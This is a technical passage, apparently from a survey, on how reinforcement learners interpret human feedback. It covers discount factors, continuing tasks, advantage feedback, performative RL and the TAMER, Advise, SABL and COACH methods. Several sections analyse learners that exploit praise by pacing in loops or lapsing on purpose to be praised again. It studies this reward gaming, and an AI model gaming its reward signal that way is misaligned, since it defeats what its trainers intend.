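Even perfectly balanced feedback would not be enough on its own, because shaping preserves a ranking of policies that comes from some other reward. If the trainer gave only such bonuses, pacing and going in would be worth the same, and a far-sighted learner would have no reason to finish. The trainer would need to give a separate reward for reaching the goal, and the learner would need to add it up as a reward.

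### Starting again instead of stopping

Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), changed the task but not the feedback. The maze had been an *episodic* task, meaning that each attempt ended at the goal and nothing that happened later counted towards it. They made it a *continuing* task, which never ends. When the robot reached the water, it went straight back to the start, and the praise it earned there counted as a consequence of reaching the water.

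The same change works in the corridor. If the dog goes back to its starting point each time it enters the house, it can earn 5, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1 and so on:

| Discount factor | Pacing at the door | Going in, if the lesson then ends | Going in, if the dog then starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 5 | 9.4 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 5 | 24.8 |
| 0.99 | 49.7 | 5 | 234.7 |
| 1 | no limit | 5 | no limit |

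Pacing earns praise on every second step, while walking to the house over and over earns it on every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, going in would therefore earn a total of 100, compared with 49.7 for pacing, even if the last step earned only +1. With γ = 1, both totals are infinite, so the learner can't compare them.

More generally, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in a continuing task, but can change it in a task that ends at a goal. Suppose each step earns −1 until the learner reaches its goal. A five-step route earns −5 and a ten-step route earns −10, so the short route is better. If the trainer adds 2 to the reward for every step, the routes earn 5 and 10, and the long one is better. In a continuing task there is always another step, so the extra 2 raises the return of every policy by the same amount.

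For the continuing maze, Knox and Stone analysed results from 107 people who had trained robots with the same five discount factors. Success rates were similar for every discount factor below 1 and highest at 0.99, but the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. The link between generous praise and failure also disappeared. Knox and Stone describe this as the first known case of a far-sighted program learning successfully from live human feedback.

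Restarting helps less when trainers praise any step along the path. With γ = 0.99, a dog that earns +1 for each step in either direction gets a return of 100 by pacing back and forth indefinitely. Walking to the house repeatedly gives the same return, unless entering the house earns something extra.

The method also requires a learner that can plan over the whole task. VI-TAMER could update all 30 cells many times per step, but this is impossible in a task with millions of situations. Knox and Stone therefore tested a version that planned only along routes of up to 40 steps from the robot's current position, so nearby cells got most of the updates. In the continuing maze with γ = 0.99, these robots took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER.

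They suspect praise was again the cause. The program gave every cell a value of zero at the start, and praise raised the values of the cells near the robot. Familiar cells then had higher values than unexplored ones, so the robot stayed close to where it had already been. It could not learn that reaching the water led to more praise until it got there.

In the maze with the pit, VI-TAMER again did much better when the task was continuing than when it was episodic. In the episodic task, the version with limited planning did better than VI-TAMER, which Knox and Stone think is because limited planning made it worse at finding the loops. A more capable learner can do worse at the task if the objective is wrong. This fits the dog experiments, where the programs that planned best were the hardest to teach.

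### What it costs to look only one step ahead

Knox and Stone recommend setting the discount factor to zero in current applications, because this prevents looping in both kinds of task and needs no planning. But since the learner doesn't look ahead, the trainer has to "micromanage" it, judging every step by its eventual consequences. If the trainer praised only the arrival at the water, such a robot would learn only the last step, while a robot with a high discount factor could work out the route from that praise alone.

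To see what the robots had learned, Knox and Stone started those that had succeeded in the continuing maze from each of ten cells that were not on the shortest route. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots found the water from all ten cells. Robots with lower discount factors were less likely to find it, which may be partly because they had visited those cells less often during training.

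They then blocked the shortest route two cells before the water. The robots with a discount factor (γ) of 0 or 0.7 had learned which way to turn in each cell, and none of them found a way round. Only one of 14 did with γ = 0.9, and one of 12 with γ = 1. Even with γ = 0.99, where the robots had gained most from looking ahead, only nine of 19 reached the water by another route.

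## Why feedback that moves with the learner is not a fixed target

The dog that paced in front of its house was adding up praise that never changed. Praise that changes with the learner's behaviour causes other problems, which are easiest to see with an ideal trainer. This trainer knows the learner's policy exactly, never gets tired, and always gives feedback equal to the advantage A^π. If learning still goes wrong, the cause must be how the learner uses the feedback.

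A few lines of algebra and some standard theorems show when adding up this feedback is safe, pointless or harmful. These results are derived mathematically and are not findings about real people.

### Feedback measured against one old policy

Suppose the trainer watches the learner for a while, works out its policy π, and judges everything against that policy from then on. Putting the formula for Q^π into the advantage gives

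A^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × (expected V^π of the next situation) − V^π(s)

This is the true reward plus a potential-based shaping bonus, with V^π as the potential, so it leaves the best policies unchanged.

The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002, gives the exact total. If the learner switches to a new policy π′ and starts from situation s₀, then

expected sum of discounted feedback = V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀)

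The total feedback for a new policy therefore equals its improvement over the old one. The old policy's value, V^π(s₀), is the same for every new policy, so the policy that collects the most feedback also collects the most true reward.

Suppose a dog can turn left for a reward of 2 or turn right towards a gate. At the gate, one path leads to a reward of 5 and the other to nothing. The dog currently turns left, and would take the wrong path if it reached the gate. Without discounting, the value of this behaviour is 2 at the start and 0 at the gate. The ideal trainer gives 0 for turning left, −2 for turning right and +5 for taking the correct path at the gate. Turning right and then taking the correct path therefore earns +3, which is the reward of 5 on that path minus the 2 for turning left.

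A learner that adds up this feedback finds the better route immediately, provided the trainer has judged the actions at the gate. A learner that looks only one step ahead keeps turning left, because 0 is better than −2, and needs another round of feedback. Once it has learned the correct path at the gate, the gate is worth 5, and the trainer gives +3 for turning right. As MacGlashan and colleagues point out, always choosing the action with the highest advantage is guaranteed to improve a policy that isn't yet the best.

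*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyses the case where the trainer compares every action with the best possible policy. The feedback is then the optimal advantage, A*, which is safe to add up at any discount factor because no later feedback can make up for a bad step.

Adding up feedback can work, but only if people keep praising the learner for being better than it was months ago. Trainers who taper their praise do the opposite.

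### Feedback measured against the current policy

Now suppose the trainer keeps up with the learner and always judges it against its current policy. The advantage compares an action with the learner's own average, so it averages to zero over the actions the learner takes:

Σ_a π(s,a) A^π(s,a) = V^π(s) − V^π(s) = 0

This holds in every situation, so the expected total is also zero. At the fork with the flower bed, the average is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0 before the dog improves and 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 afterwards. Shah and colleagues use this to prove that a variant of COACH converges. The feedback on later steps averages to zero, which leaves only the feedback on the action itself.

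Since every policy has an expected total of zero, total feedback can't rank policies. When the learner improves from π to π′, it gains V^π′ − V^π by the old standard, but the trainer's standard rises by the same amount, which cancels the gain. A designer who plotted total feedback per session would see a noisy flat line even if training was going very well. A program that searched for the policy with the highest total would be choosing based on noise.

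The individual judgements still rank the actions correctly. Adding up the feedback throws this information away.

### Mixing feedback from different stages

Real learners usually have a mix of old and new feedback. A learner that stores a prediction for each action updates that prediction only when it takes the action, so some predictions may date from the start of training and others from the past minute.

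Suppose a dog can be at X or Y. From X, it can go to Y or leave through a gap in the hedge, which ends the lesson with no reward. From Y, it can go back to X or enter its house, which ends the lesson with a reward of 4. Steps carry no penalty, and rewards are not discounted.

Early on, the dog always enters the house from Y but goes from X to Y only a quarter of the time, so Y is worth 4 and X is worth 1. Moving from X to Y earns +3. Later, the dog always goes from X to Y, so X is also worth 4, and going back from Y to X brings no penalty.

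| Move | Early feedback | Late feedback | Mixed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to Y | +3 | 0 | +3 (early) |
| Y to X | −3 | 0 | 0 (late) |
| Whole circuit | 0 | 0 | +3 |

Going from X to Y and back achieves nothing, and the feedback from either stage alone adds up to zero over the circuit. But if the dog got its feedback for going from X to Y early and only tried going back later, the mixed feedback adds up to +3 per circuit.

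Entering the house earns 0 at both stages, because the dog already does that at Y. The dog can therefore end the lesson for 0, or go back for 0 and then expect +3, so it will go back at any discount factor above zero. The dog in the corridor, by comparison, went into its house if its discount factor was below about 0.905.

The false profit from any undiscounted loop is the sum of the contributions from each situation in it. Each situation contributes its value when the trainer judged the step into it, minus its value when the trainer judged the step out of it. Here, X contributes 4 − 1 = 3 and Y contributes 4 − 4 = 0, so the false profit is 3 per circuit. The opposite mixture, with late feedback for the step from X to Y and early feedback for the step from Y to X, gives −3 per circuit, which would only discourage the dog from going back.

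The loop appears because different moves have feedback from different stages, which is hard to avoid when a learner's choice of actions changes as it learns. The age of the feedback alone doesn't cause the loop. If the trainer had judged both moves at both stages and the dog had averaged the results, the averages would be +1.5 for X to Y and −1.5 for Y to X, which cancel.

An attentive trainer might break the loop. If the dog goes round in circles, its policy becomes worthless, so X and Y both drop to 0 and the trainer gives +4 for entering the house. A learner that updates its predictions could then start finishing the task again. But a learner that trains on stored feedback would never receive this correction.

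### A trainer who praises every recovery

The ideal trainer gives negative feedback as well as positive. We can see why this matters from a trainer who gives +1 when behaviour improves on the previous step and no feedback otherwise, and so never penalizes the learner for getting worse.

Suppose the learner starts out behaving badly and has a discount factor of 0.9. If it switches to good behaviour and stays there, it gets +1 once, so its return is 1. If it alternates between good and bad behaviour, it gets +1 on every second step:

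1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.6561 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

Alternating is worth more than five times as much as consistently behaving well. It is also better at any other discount factor above zero, because consistently behaving well earns nothing after the first step.

If each lapse costs −1, alternating is worth much less:

1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − 0.729 + … = 1 / 1.9 ≈ 0.53

Staying good is now the better choice. At this discount factor, alternating stops being worthwhile once the penalty for a lapse exceeds 0.9, which is slightly less than the reward for recovering.

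The trainer who penalizes lapses is closely related to the ideal trainer. Suppose the learner behaves well with probability p on each step. A good step receives +1 only after a bad one, so its reward averages 1 − p. A bad step receives −1 only after a good one, so its reward averages −p. These are exactly the advantages of two actions worth 1 and 0. Without the penalty, a bad step receives 0 instead of −p on average, and the learner can gain reward by alternating between good and bad steps.

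A learner that looks only one step ahead can drift into alternating between good and bad behaviour. Suppose it records silence as a reward of 0, has a step size of 0.5, and initially predicts 0 for both kinds of behaviour. The first +1 for good behaviour raises that prediction to 0.5, and three good steps met with silence lower it to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The prediction for bad behaviour is still 0, so if the learner sometimes chooses at random between nearly equal options, it will soon behave badly. When it next behaves well, the trainer praises it, the prediction for good behaviour rises to about 0.53, and the decline starts again.

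A far-sighted learner that has learned that good behaviour earns praise after a lapse will lapse in order to be praised again, even without a tie. Counting only the next step's praise, the lapse has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, whereas another good step earns nothing by itself.

These two cases need different fixes. Ignoring silence stops the drift, because the prediction stays at 0.5, but it doesn't remove the reward for lapsing. Setting the discount factor to zero removes that reward, but the learner can still drift. Scolding lapses helps with both, since it lowers the prediction for bad behaviour and reduces the reward from alternating.

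The far-sighted learner's mistake also resembles circling in the corridor. If the learner can remember its previous step, we can count that step as part of the situation. The trainer's feedback is then a fixed reward again, and going from good to bad and back is a positive-reward loop. Such a learner oscillates only if the feedback depends on its earlier behaviour and its return adds this feedback up.

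### Letting the feedback settle

With advantage feedback, changes in the policy change the feedback, which changes the policy again, so both have to converge together. One possible remedy is to change the policy slowly enough for the learner's estimates to keep up with the feedback. Shah and colleagues suggest something similar for Q-learning, conjecturing that carefully lowering the learning rate over time could stabilize the process. They point to Konda and Borkar's work on *two-timescale* algorithms, which adjust their estimates quickly and their policy slowly.

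Optimizing this feedback as a fixed reward could plausibly work. If the policy barely changes while the learner updates its estimates, the feedback is nearly the same as feedback measured against one old policy, which the learner can safely add up. The correct answer, A*, is also a fixed point of Q-learning. Once the policy is optimal, the ideal trainer's feedback equals A*, and estimates equal to A* then satisfy the Q-learning rule because A* is 0 for the best action in every situation.

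But nobody has shown that Q-learning reaches that point. It normally chooses the action with the highest estimate, so its policy can change completely when one estimate overtakes another by a tiny amount. Lowering the learning rate makes these switches less frequent but no smaller. A learner that changed its action probabilities gradually would fit the two-timescale idea better.

Simulations of Q-learning have given mixed results. It appeared to converge under advantage feedback in Shah and colleagues' 10-by-10 grid, based on the average of ten runs of 150 attempts each. In MacGlashan and colleagues' simulations, it performed poorly for much longer and sometimes never learned the task.

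### When repeated retraining settles

Researchers have also studied learners that change their own rewards in settings more general than human training. For example, a recommender system can change what its users like, and a self-driving car can change how pedestrians behave. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced a framework for such cases, in which deploying a policy changes the reward function and may also change the consequences of each action. In *repeated retraining*, the learner finds the best policy for the new environment as if it were fixed, deploys that policy, and repeats the process.

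A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best policy for the environment it brings about. It is *performatively optimal* if it gets the most reward once the environment has responded to it.

With the ideal trainer, every policy earns an expected total of zero after the trainer has responded, so every policy is performatively optimal, including the worst one. But only the truly best policies are stable, because feedback measured against any other policy makes a better one look more attractive. Retraining would find a best policy in a single round if the trainer judged every action in every situation.

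In other environments, the learner's predictions may never settle. Suppose a learner has to predict a number, and predicting θ causes the number to become 1 − εθ, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the number. The learner then uses the number it sees as its next prediction. If ε = 0.5, its predictions go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75 and so on, approaching 2/3. If ε = 1, they alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

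*Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the idea of stability for predictions and proved a general version of this result. Retraining settles if the response is weak enough compared with the curvature of the learner's error function, and can fail to settle once the response reaches that limit. For squared error, as in this example, the limit is ε = 1.

When outcomes change abruptly with the prediction, there may be no stable prediction for retraining to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Retraining again alternates between 0 and 1, but this time no stable prediction exists. The best prediction, given how the outcome responds, is 1/2. A trainer who praises a behaviour until it becomes common and then suddenly stops might produce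 a similar jump in feedback.

For reinforcement learning, Mandal and colleagues made retraining settle by adding a penalty, with weight λ, for relying too heavily on a few situations and actions. They proved that it converges to a stable policy for the penalized objective if the environment responds smoothly and λ is large enough. If only the rewards change, λ has to exceed

24 S^1.5 ε_r / (1 − γ)⁴

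where S is the number of situations and ε_r measures how strongly rewards respond. For a maze with 30 cells and γ = 0.9, this is about 39 million times ε_r. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so much smaller penalties may work.

In Mandal and colleagues' simulations, a penalty weighted by λ could help retraining settle. One program chose moves across a grid, and a group of simulated followers, who adapted to its policy, could override them. With λ = 1, retraining failed to settle when the followers responded very abruptly. With a smoother response, it settled only if λ was large enough, and larger penalties made it settle faster. A version that adjusted its policy in small steps also settled, but it diverged when the steps were large.

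The penalty also has a cost, which we can see with the trainer who praises recoveries and ignores lapses. Suppose the learner behaves well with probability p during one round, so that good behaviour earns 1 − p on average and bad behaviour earns 0. For the next round, it chooses the probability p′ that maximizes

p′(1 − p) − (λ/2) × [p′² + (1 − p′)²]

The solution is p′ = 1/2 + (1 − p)/(2λ), or 1 if this is greater than 1. Starting from behaviour that is always bad, we get:

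| Penalty weight λ | Share of good behaviour in successive rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0%, 100%, then a tie | Depends on how the learner breaks ties |
| 0.1 | 0%, 100%, 50%, 100%, 50%, … | Cycles forever |
| 1 | 0%, 100%, 50%, 75%, 62.5%, … | Settles at about 67% |

Any positive penalty weight λ up to 0.5 produces the same cycle as 0.1. Larger weights make the behaviour settle, but always below 75% good. If the trainer also punished lapses, good behaviour would always earn 1 more than bad behaviour, and the learner would reach 100% good behaviour in the first round and stay there for any λ up to 1.

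### Why a stable policy need not be the best

Mandal and colleagues give a simple example in which a stable policy earns less than an unstable one. A learner repeatedly chooses between actions a and b, taking a with probability θ. Action a pays 1/2 − εθ and b pays 1/2 + εθ, so b pays more when the learner chooses a more often. If ε = 0.2, always choosing b earns 0.5 per step, and this policy is stable because both actions then pay the same. Choosing a with probability θ = 0.25 earns 0.525 per step on average, but this policy isn't stable. Since b pays more than a, a retrained learner would always choose b, and its reward would fall to 0.5 per step.

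Later work has therefore tried to find performatively optimal policies directly. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first method proven to find one in a reasonable computing time, again provided the penalty is strong enough. The method tries slightly different policies, measures the reward for each after the environment has responded, and adjusts the policy in the direction that increases reward. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the performance difference lemma that accounts for the environment's response, and builds a learning algorithm on it.

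These methods make sense if the reward is what the designer wants, but this isn't true of praise. If a learner with no memory of its last step behaves well with probability p, the trainer who ignores lapses gives it an average reward of p(1 − p) per step. This is highest at p = 1/2, so the performatively optimal policy for such a learner is to misbehave half the time. Always behaving well is the only stable policy, but it earns no praise. With the ideal trainer, every policy earns the same, so searching for the highest total is pointless. For human feedback, a stable policy is a more sensible goal than the policy that earns the most praise.

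Some newer results on stability also suit human trainers better. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024), each environment depends on the previous one and the current policy, much like a trainer whose expectations lag behind the learner's progress. Its method can keep a policy in use for several rounds before retraining, which gives the environment time to adjust. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence proof to learners that describe situations by features instead of storing each one separately.

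*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) removes the requirement that rewards respond smoothly. The learner makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward under the current policy, and the result is a random mixture of all the policies the learner has used. If the rewards are the only thing that responds to the learner, this mixture approaches stability however abruptly the rewards change. This means that no single policy would have earned much more from the same series of reward functions.

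With an ideal trainer, the mixture falls short of stability by exactly as much as its average true return falls short of the best policy's, by the performance difference lemma. The update is also simpler. Feedback on later steps averages to zero, so the learner only has to make an action more likely when the trainer praises it and less likely when the trainer scolds it.

But the guarantee is weak for realistic amounts of training. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10, and the guarantee still allows a shortfall of about 0.59 after 10,000 rounds. It also holds only if the trainer changes nothing but the feedback. A trainer who moves a ball to lure a robot changes the probabilities of what the robot's actions lead to. If those probabilities can shift by a total of just 0.01, the guarantee is almost uninformative, because it allows an extra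 shortfall of 9.

### Evidence of oscillation with human trainers

There seems to be no direct evidence that learners oscillate in this way with human trainers. None of the work on performative reinforcement learning described here tested for oscillation with people giving praise and scolding, and the studies of human trainers didn't measure how often a behaviour disappeared and came back.

The closest case is TAMER's forgetting on the TurtleBot, which could be one turn of a cycle, but MacGlashan and colleagues don't describe a repeated pattern. The published results of their simulations can't show one either, because they give only the number of steps to the goal. That number can be high for a learner that alternates or for one that hasn't learned the way.

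The second Tetris experiment by Knox, Glass and colleagues suggests that a lapse in the learner's play can prompt people to give feedback again. But the researchers had written the lapses into the programs, which hadn't learned to lapse as a way of getting feedback.

It is also unclear how strongly real trainers punish a lapse. In MacGlashan and colleagues' online experiment, people on average scolded a virtual dog whose behaviour had got worse, unlike the trainer who ignores lapses. But in Ho and colleagues' study, loops earned positive total feedback that nearly vanished after seven perfect days, which suggests that people don't at first punish a wrong turn enough to cancel the praise. To find out whether this is enough to cause oscillation, researchers would have to let a learner lapse and recover several times with the same trainer and record the feedback each time.

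## Which reading of the feedback removes the failures

When a trainer presses +1 after a dog steps onto the path, a learner can interpret the press in at least four ways: as a reward to add to a total, a score to predict for that step, evidence that the step was correct, or a measure of how much better the step was than the dog's usual behaviour.

According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main theoretical lesson of this research is that human feedback is not a reward in the usual sense. That is a reason not to add feedback up, but adding it up is right for some trainers, and each alternative has its own weaknesses.

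### Rewards and scores

Adding up feedback works best when the trainer only judges results. Suppose a trainer gives 5 when the dog reaches its house, −1 when it steps into a flower bed, and nothing otherwise. Q-learning can learn the whole route from this feedback and is proven to converge to the best policy. TAMER would learn only the last step. MacGlashan and colleagues also mention that the chat character Cobot and a prosthetic arm controller had some success using feedback as reward.

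But most trainers also praise steps along the way, and a learner that adds up feedback can end up repeating those steps in a loop. If the praise changes as the dog improves, old and new feedback can also add up to a misleadingly positive total.

TAMER's main attraction is speed. Knox and Stone reported that their first version learned Tetris about ten times faster than the best programs without a trainer. TAMER also avoids loops, because it maximizes only the next score.

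The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes TAMER as treating feedback as the value of an action under a fixed, ideal policy. Under that interpretation, praise for a correct action should not fade. If it does, TAMER lowers the action's score and so unlearns the action.

Shah and colleagues suggest that TAMER could still handle advantage feedback if its predictions kept up as the feedback changed, because the action with the highest advantage is the best one. But its predictions for actions it has not taken recently will be out of date.

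### Evidence about the right action

A learner called Advise, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* (2013), counts labels instead of predicting scores. For each action in each situation, it takes the number of times the trainer said "right" and subtracts the number of times the trainer said "wrong". If the difference is Δ and each label is correct with probability C, then the probability that the action is right is

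C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives 80%, two give 94% and three give 98%. One "right" label and one "wrong" label cancel out and give 50%, the same as no labels.

Fading praise does no harm in Advise, because silence leaves the label count unchanged and even the faintest praise adds one to it. Loops aren't a problem either, because Advise never adds praise to the return. It learns from ordinary rewards separately, then multiplies the resulting action probabilities by those it gets from feedback.

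Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer with access to a list of the right actions. On a scale where 0 is the performance of the same program without feedback and 1 is the best possible, Advise scored 0.77 in a small version of Pac-Man when the trainer labelled every action correctly. Treating the labels as extra reward scored 0.54. In Frogger, Advise scored 0.45 and extra reward scored 0.11. When the trainer labelled only half the actions and got 80% of those labels right, Advise scored lower than extra reward in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17) but higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05).

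The simulated trainer never changed a label as the program improved. Advise can go wrong when a trainer praises a half-right action only while it is an improvement. Suppose the trainer praises it ten times before the learner discovers the best action. Advise assumes that only one action is right, so with C = 0.8 each "right" label multiplies the odds favouring that action over its rival by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After ten labels, the odds favour the half-right action by 4¹⁰, or about a million, to one.

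The trainer then stops giving feedback on the half-right action, and Advise keeps choosing it. If the dog does try the best action and the trainer praises it three times, the odds are still more than 16,000 to one against that action. The trainer would have to praise the best action ten times, or scold the half-right one ten times, to make the odds even.

In their preprint, MacGlashan and colleagues say that Advise and SABL, the learner that estimates its trainer's habits, support none of the three habits of animal trainers. This seems too strong for diminishing praise, which Advise can handle, but it is right about temporary praise. A designer could let all the counts decay at the same rate, so that a few recent labels could outweigh many old ones. The counts would keep their order during silence, so the learner would still prefer a finished behaviour, but it would become less certain about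 everything the trainer had stopped commenting on.

SABL also treats feedback as evidence, but it includes silence. As Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues explain in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), it assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ⁺ if the action seemed correct and μ⁻ if it seemed wrong. This gives

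probability of silence after a correct action = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

probability of silence after a wrong action = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

Loftin and colleagues asked people to train an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. SABL, which in this test assumed that silence was uninformative, learned the correct response to all twelve starting points in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that treated feedback as numbers. In a second study, a version that infers the trainer's habits during training learned every correct response in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the original.

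Counting silence as evidence can bring unlearning back. Of the 227 trainers whose habits Loftin and colleagues classified, 125 usually praised correct actions and usually said nothing about wrong ones. To simulate learning from such trainers, Loftin and colleagues used ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. With these values, one press of praise multiplies the odds that an action is right by 19, and one silence divides them by about 6. Two silences therefore more than cancel one press of praise, even if the trainer has gone quiet because they are satisfied.

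### How COACH uses feedback

COACH is a *policy gradient* method, which means that it adjusts the policy directly instead of first estimating what each action is worth. The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ. The gradient ∇π(s,a) describes how the probability of action a in situation s would change if each of these numbers increased slightly. Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999 that the expected return rises fastest in the direction

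Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a ∇π(s,a) Q^π(s,a)

Here d^π(s) measures how often the learner visits situation s, with later visits counting less. The formula makes actions with high Q-values more likely, especially in situations the learner visits often.

The learner can't calculate this sum directly, but it can approximate it by acting. After taking action a in situation s and receiving feedback f, COACH changes its numbers by

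Δθ = α ∇π(s,a) f / π(s,a)

Dividing by π(s,a) corrects for the learner taking some actions more often than others. The update in situation s, averaged over the learner's actions, is α Σ_a ∇π(s,a) f(s,a). If the feedback f equals Q^π, this is the policy gradient.

The average update stays the same if the trainer subtracts any amount v(s) that depends on the situation but not on the action. This adds the term

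−v(s) Σ_a ∇π(s,a) = 0

which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1, so an increase in one means an equal decrease in the others. The advantage is the case where v(s) = V^π(s).

Many policy gradient methods have an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates whether each step went better or worse than expected. With an accurate critic, these estimates average out to the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues removed the critic and used the trainer's feedback in place of its estimates.

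### What a single press does

In their simulations, MacGlashan and colleagues gave COACH a *softmax* policy. Each action has a preference θ(s,a), and its probability is

π(s,a) = exp θ(s,a) / Σ_b exp θ(s,b)

Actions with equal preferences are equally likely, and a lead of 1 makes an action about 2.7 times as likely as its rival. The COACH update then becomes

Δθ(s,a) = αf [1 − π(s,a)] for the action the learner took

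Δθ(s,b) = −αf π(s,b) for every other action b

Praise raises the preference for the chosen action and lowers the preferences for all others, so even weak praise makes the chosen action more likely. Silence leaves the preferences unchanged. Suppose the robot that lost its "stay" behaviour has a preference of 5 for staying and 3 for driving forward, and the step size is 0.6. It stays 88% of the time, and a single +1 for staying raises this to 89.5%, whereas under TAMER the same +1 made the robot drive off.

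We can check the effect of subtracting v(s) at the fork with the flower bed, where the dog takes the path 20% of the time. Ignoring the step size, the dog's preference for the path changes by 0.8f when it takes the path and by −0.2f when it takes the bed. The average change is

0.2 × 0.8 × f(path) − 0.8 × 0.2 × f(bed) = 0.16 × [f(path) − f(bed)]

Only the gap between the two numbers matters:

| Feedback | For the path | For the bed | Average change in preference for the path |
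|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.16 |
| Q-value | +4.5 | +3.5 | +0.16 |
| Q-value minus 10 | −5.5 | −6.5 | +0.16 |

A trainer's changing standards do COACH little harm because expectations that rise too early or too late shift all the feedback in a situation by the same amount, and that shift cancels out on average. COACH also discards each piece of feedback after using it once, so it never compares an old score with a new one.

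A single update can still make a bad action more likely. A trainer whose feedback is Q-values gives the dog +3.5 for stepping into the flower bed, so the dog becomes more likely to do it again. The dog learns correctly only because it gets more for taking the path. If the trainer praises nearly every action and the step size is large, the dog can settle on a bad action just because it tried that action first. Advantage feedback avoids this because it is negative for stepping into the bed.

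COACH carries early praise forward in its preferences, but less of it than Advise does. Suppose the half-right and best actions start with equal preferences and the step size is 0.5. Ten presses of +1 for the half-right action raise its probability to 91%, with each press adding less than the one before. Three presses of +1 for the best action then make it slightly more likely than the half-right one, whereas Advise needed ten to reach even odds. With a smaller step size, COACH would need more than three.

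### Why the loops lose their pull

The dog in the corridor paced outside its house because stepping back from the door gave it another chance to earn +1. In the basic form of COACH, a press affects only the action the dog has just taken. Stepping back earns 0, so it doesn't become more likely, and the +1 that follows strengthens only the step forward. Going into the house earns +5 and becomes more likely each time the dog does it.

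The drawback is that an action with delayed benefits gets no credit unless the trainer praises it immediately. For real-time training, MacGlashan and colleagues therefore added an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions that lets one press affect all of them. If the effect shrinks by a factor λ with each step, the total feedback credited to an action is

f₁ + λf₂ + λ²f₃ + …

where f₁ is the feedback on the action itself and the rest is feedback on later steps. This is the formula for the return, with λ in place of γ. With λ = 0.95, one of the values on the TurtleBot, a dog that steps back from the door and keeps pacing credits that step with about 9.7, compared with 5 for going in. A long trace can therefore bring loops back if the trainer steadily praises good steps. If the feedback is the true advantage, the later terms average to zero and the trace only adds noise.

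| Interpretation of feedback | When praise fades or stops | When the trainer steadily praises good steps | When feedback changes with the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to add up (Q-learning) | Silence lowers estimates, but slowly if the learner looks far ahead | Loops at high discount factors | Old and new feedback can create false profits |
| Score to predict (TAMER) | Weak praise can cause unlearning | No loops | New scores compete with outdated ones |
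| Evidence about the right action (Advise) | Behaviour stays | No loops | Temporary praise counts as lasting evidence |
| Evidence that includes silence (SABL) | Depends on what the learner takes silence to mean | No loops | Temporary praise counts as lasting evidence |
| Advantage (COACH without a trace) | Behaviour stays | No loops | Learns correctly on average |
| Advantage (COACH with a long trace) | Behaviour stays | Loops are possible | Learns correctly on average, with more noise |

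### What the convergence result requires

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals Q^π(s,a) − v(s) on average. The policy π is the learner's current one, so the trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know it exactly. The standard theory also requires step sizes to shrink over time, fast enough for the effect of noise to vanish but slowly enough for the learner to keep making progress.

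Since v(s) can be anything, the trainer doesn't need to know exactly how well the learner does on average. Estimating Q^π is harder, because the trainer has to predict how the learner will behave after the action.

People also press buttons instead of calculating exact values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applies COACH to neural networks and allows only −1, 0 and +1 as feedback, which shows the learner which way to move but not how far. For a softmax policy with separate preferences in every situation, we can show that this is enough for improvement. Suppose the trainer gives +1 to every action with a positive advantage and −1 to every action with a negative one. The average change in the preference for action b is then proportional to

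π(s,b) × [f(s,b) − average feedback in s]

The average feedback lies between −1 and +1, so on average, actions with a positive advantage never lose preference and actions with a negative advantage never gain any. A small enough average step can't make the policy worse. This argument doesn't apply to neural networks, where one weight affects many situations and the size of the feedback determines how the learner trades those situations off against each other.

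Even with perfect feedback, the result guarantees only a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change would improve but that may be far from the best. For example, the dog could turn left for a reward of 2, or turn right towards a gate where one path leads to a reward of 5. If it picks the correct path at the gate only 10% of the time, turning right is worth 0.5 on average. The ideal trainer therefore scolds it for turning right, so it gets less practice at the gate and may settle for the reward of 2. A trainer who overestimated the dog and praised it for turning right would do better, and so would one who started the lesson at the gate.

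### The missing discount factor

Shah and colleagues object that COACH leaves out the discount factor. In their example, a learner starts in the middle of five situations. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately and nothing afterwards. The return is 4 + 10γ for going left and 10 for going right, so going left is better only when γ is above 0.6.

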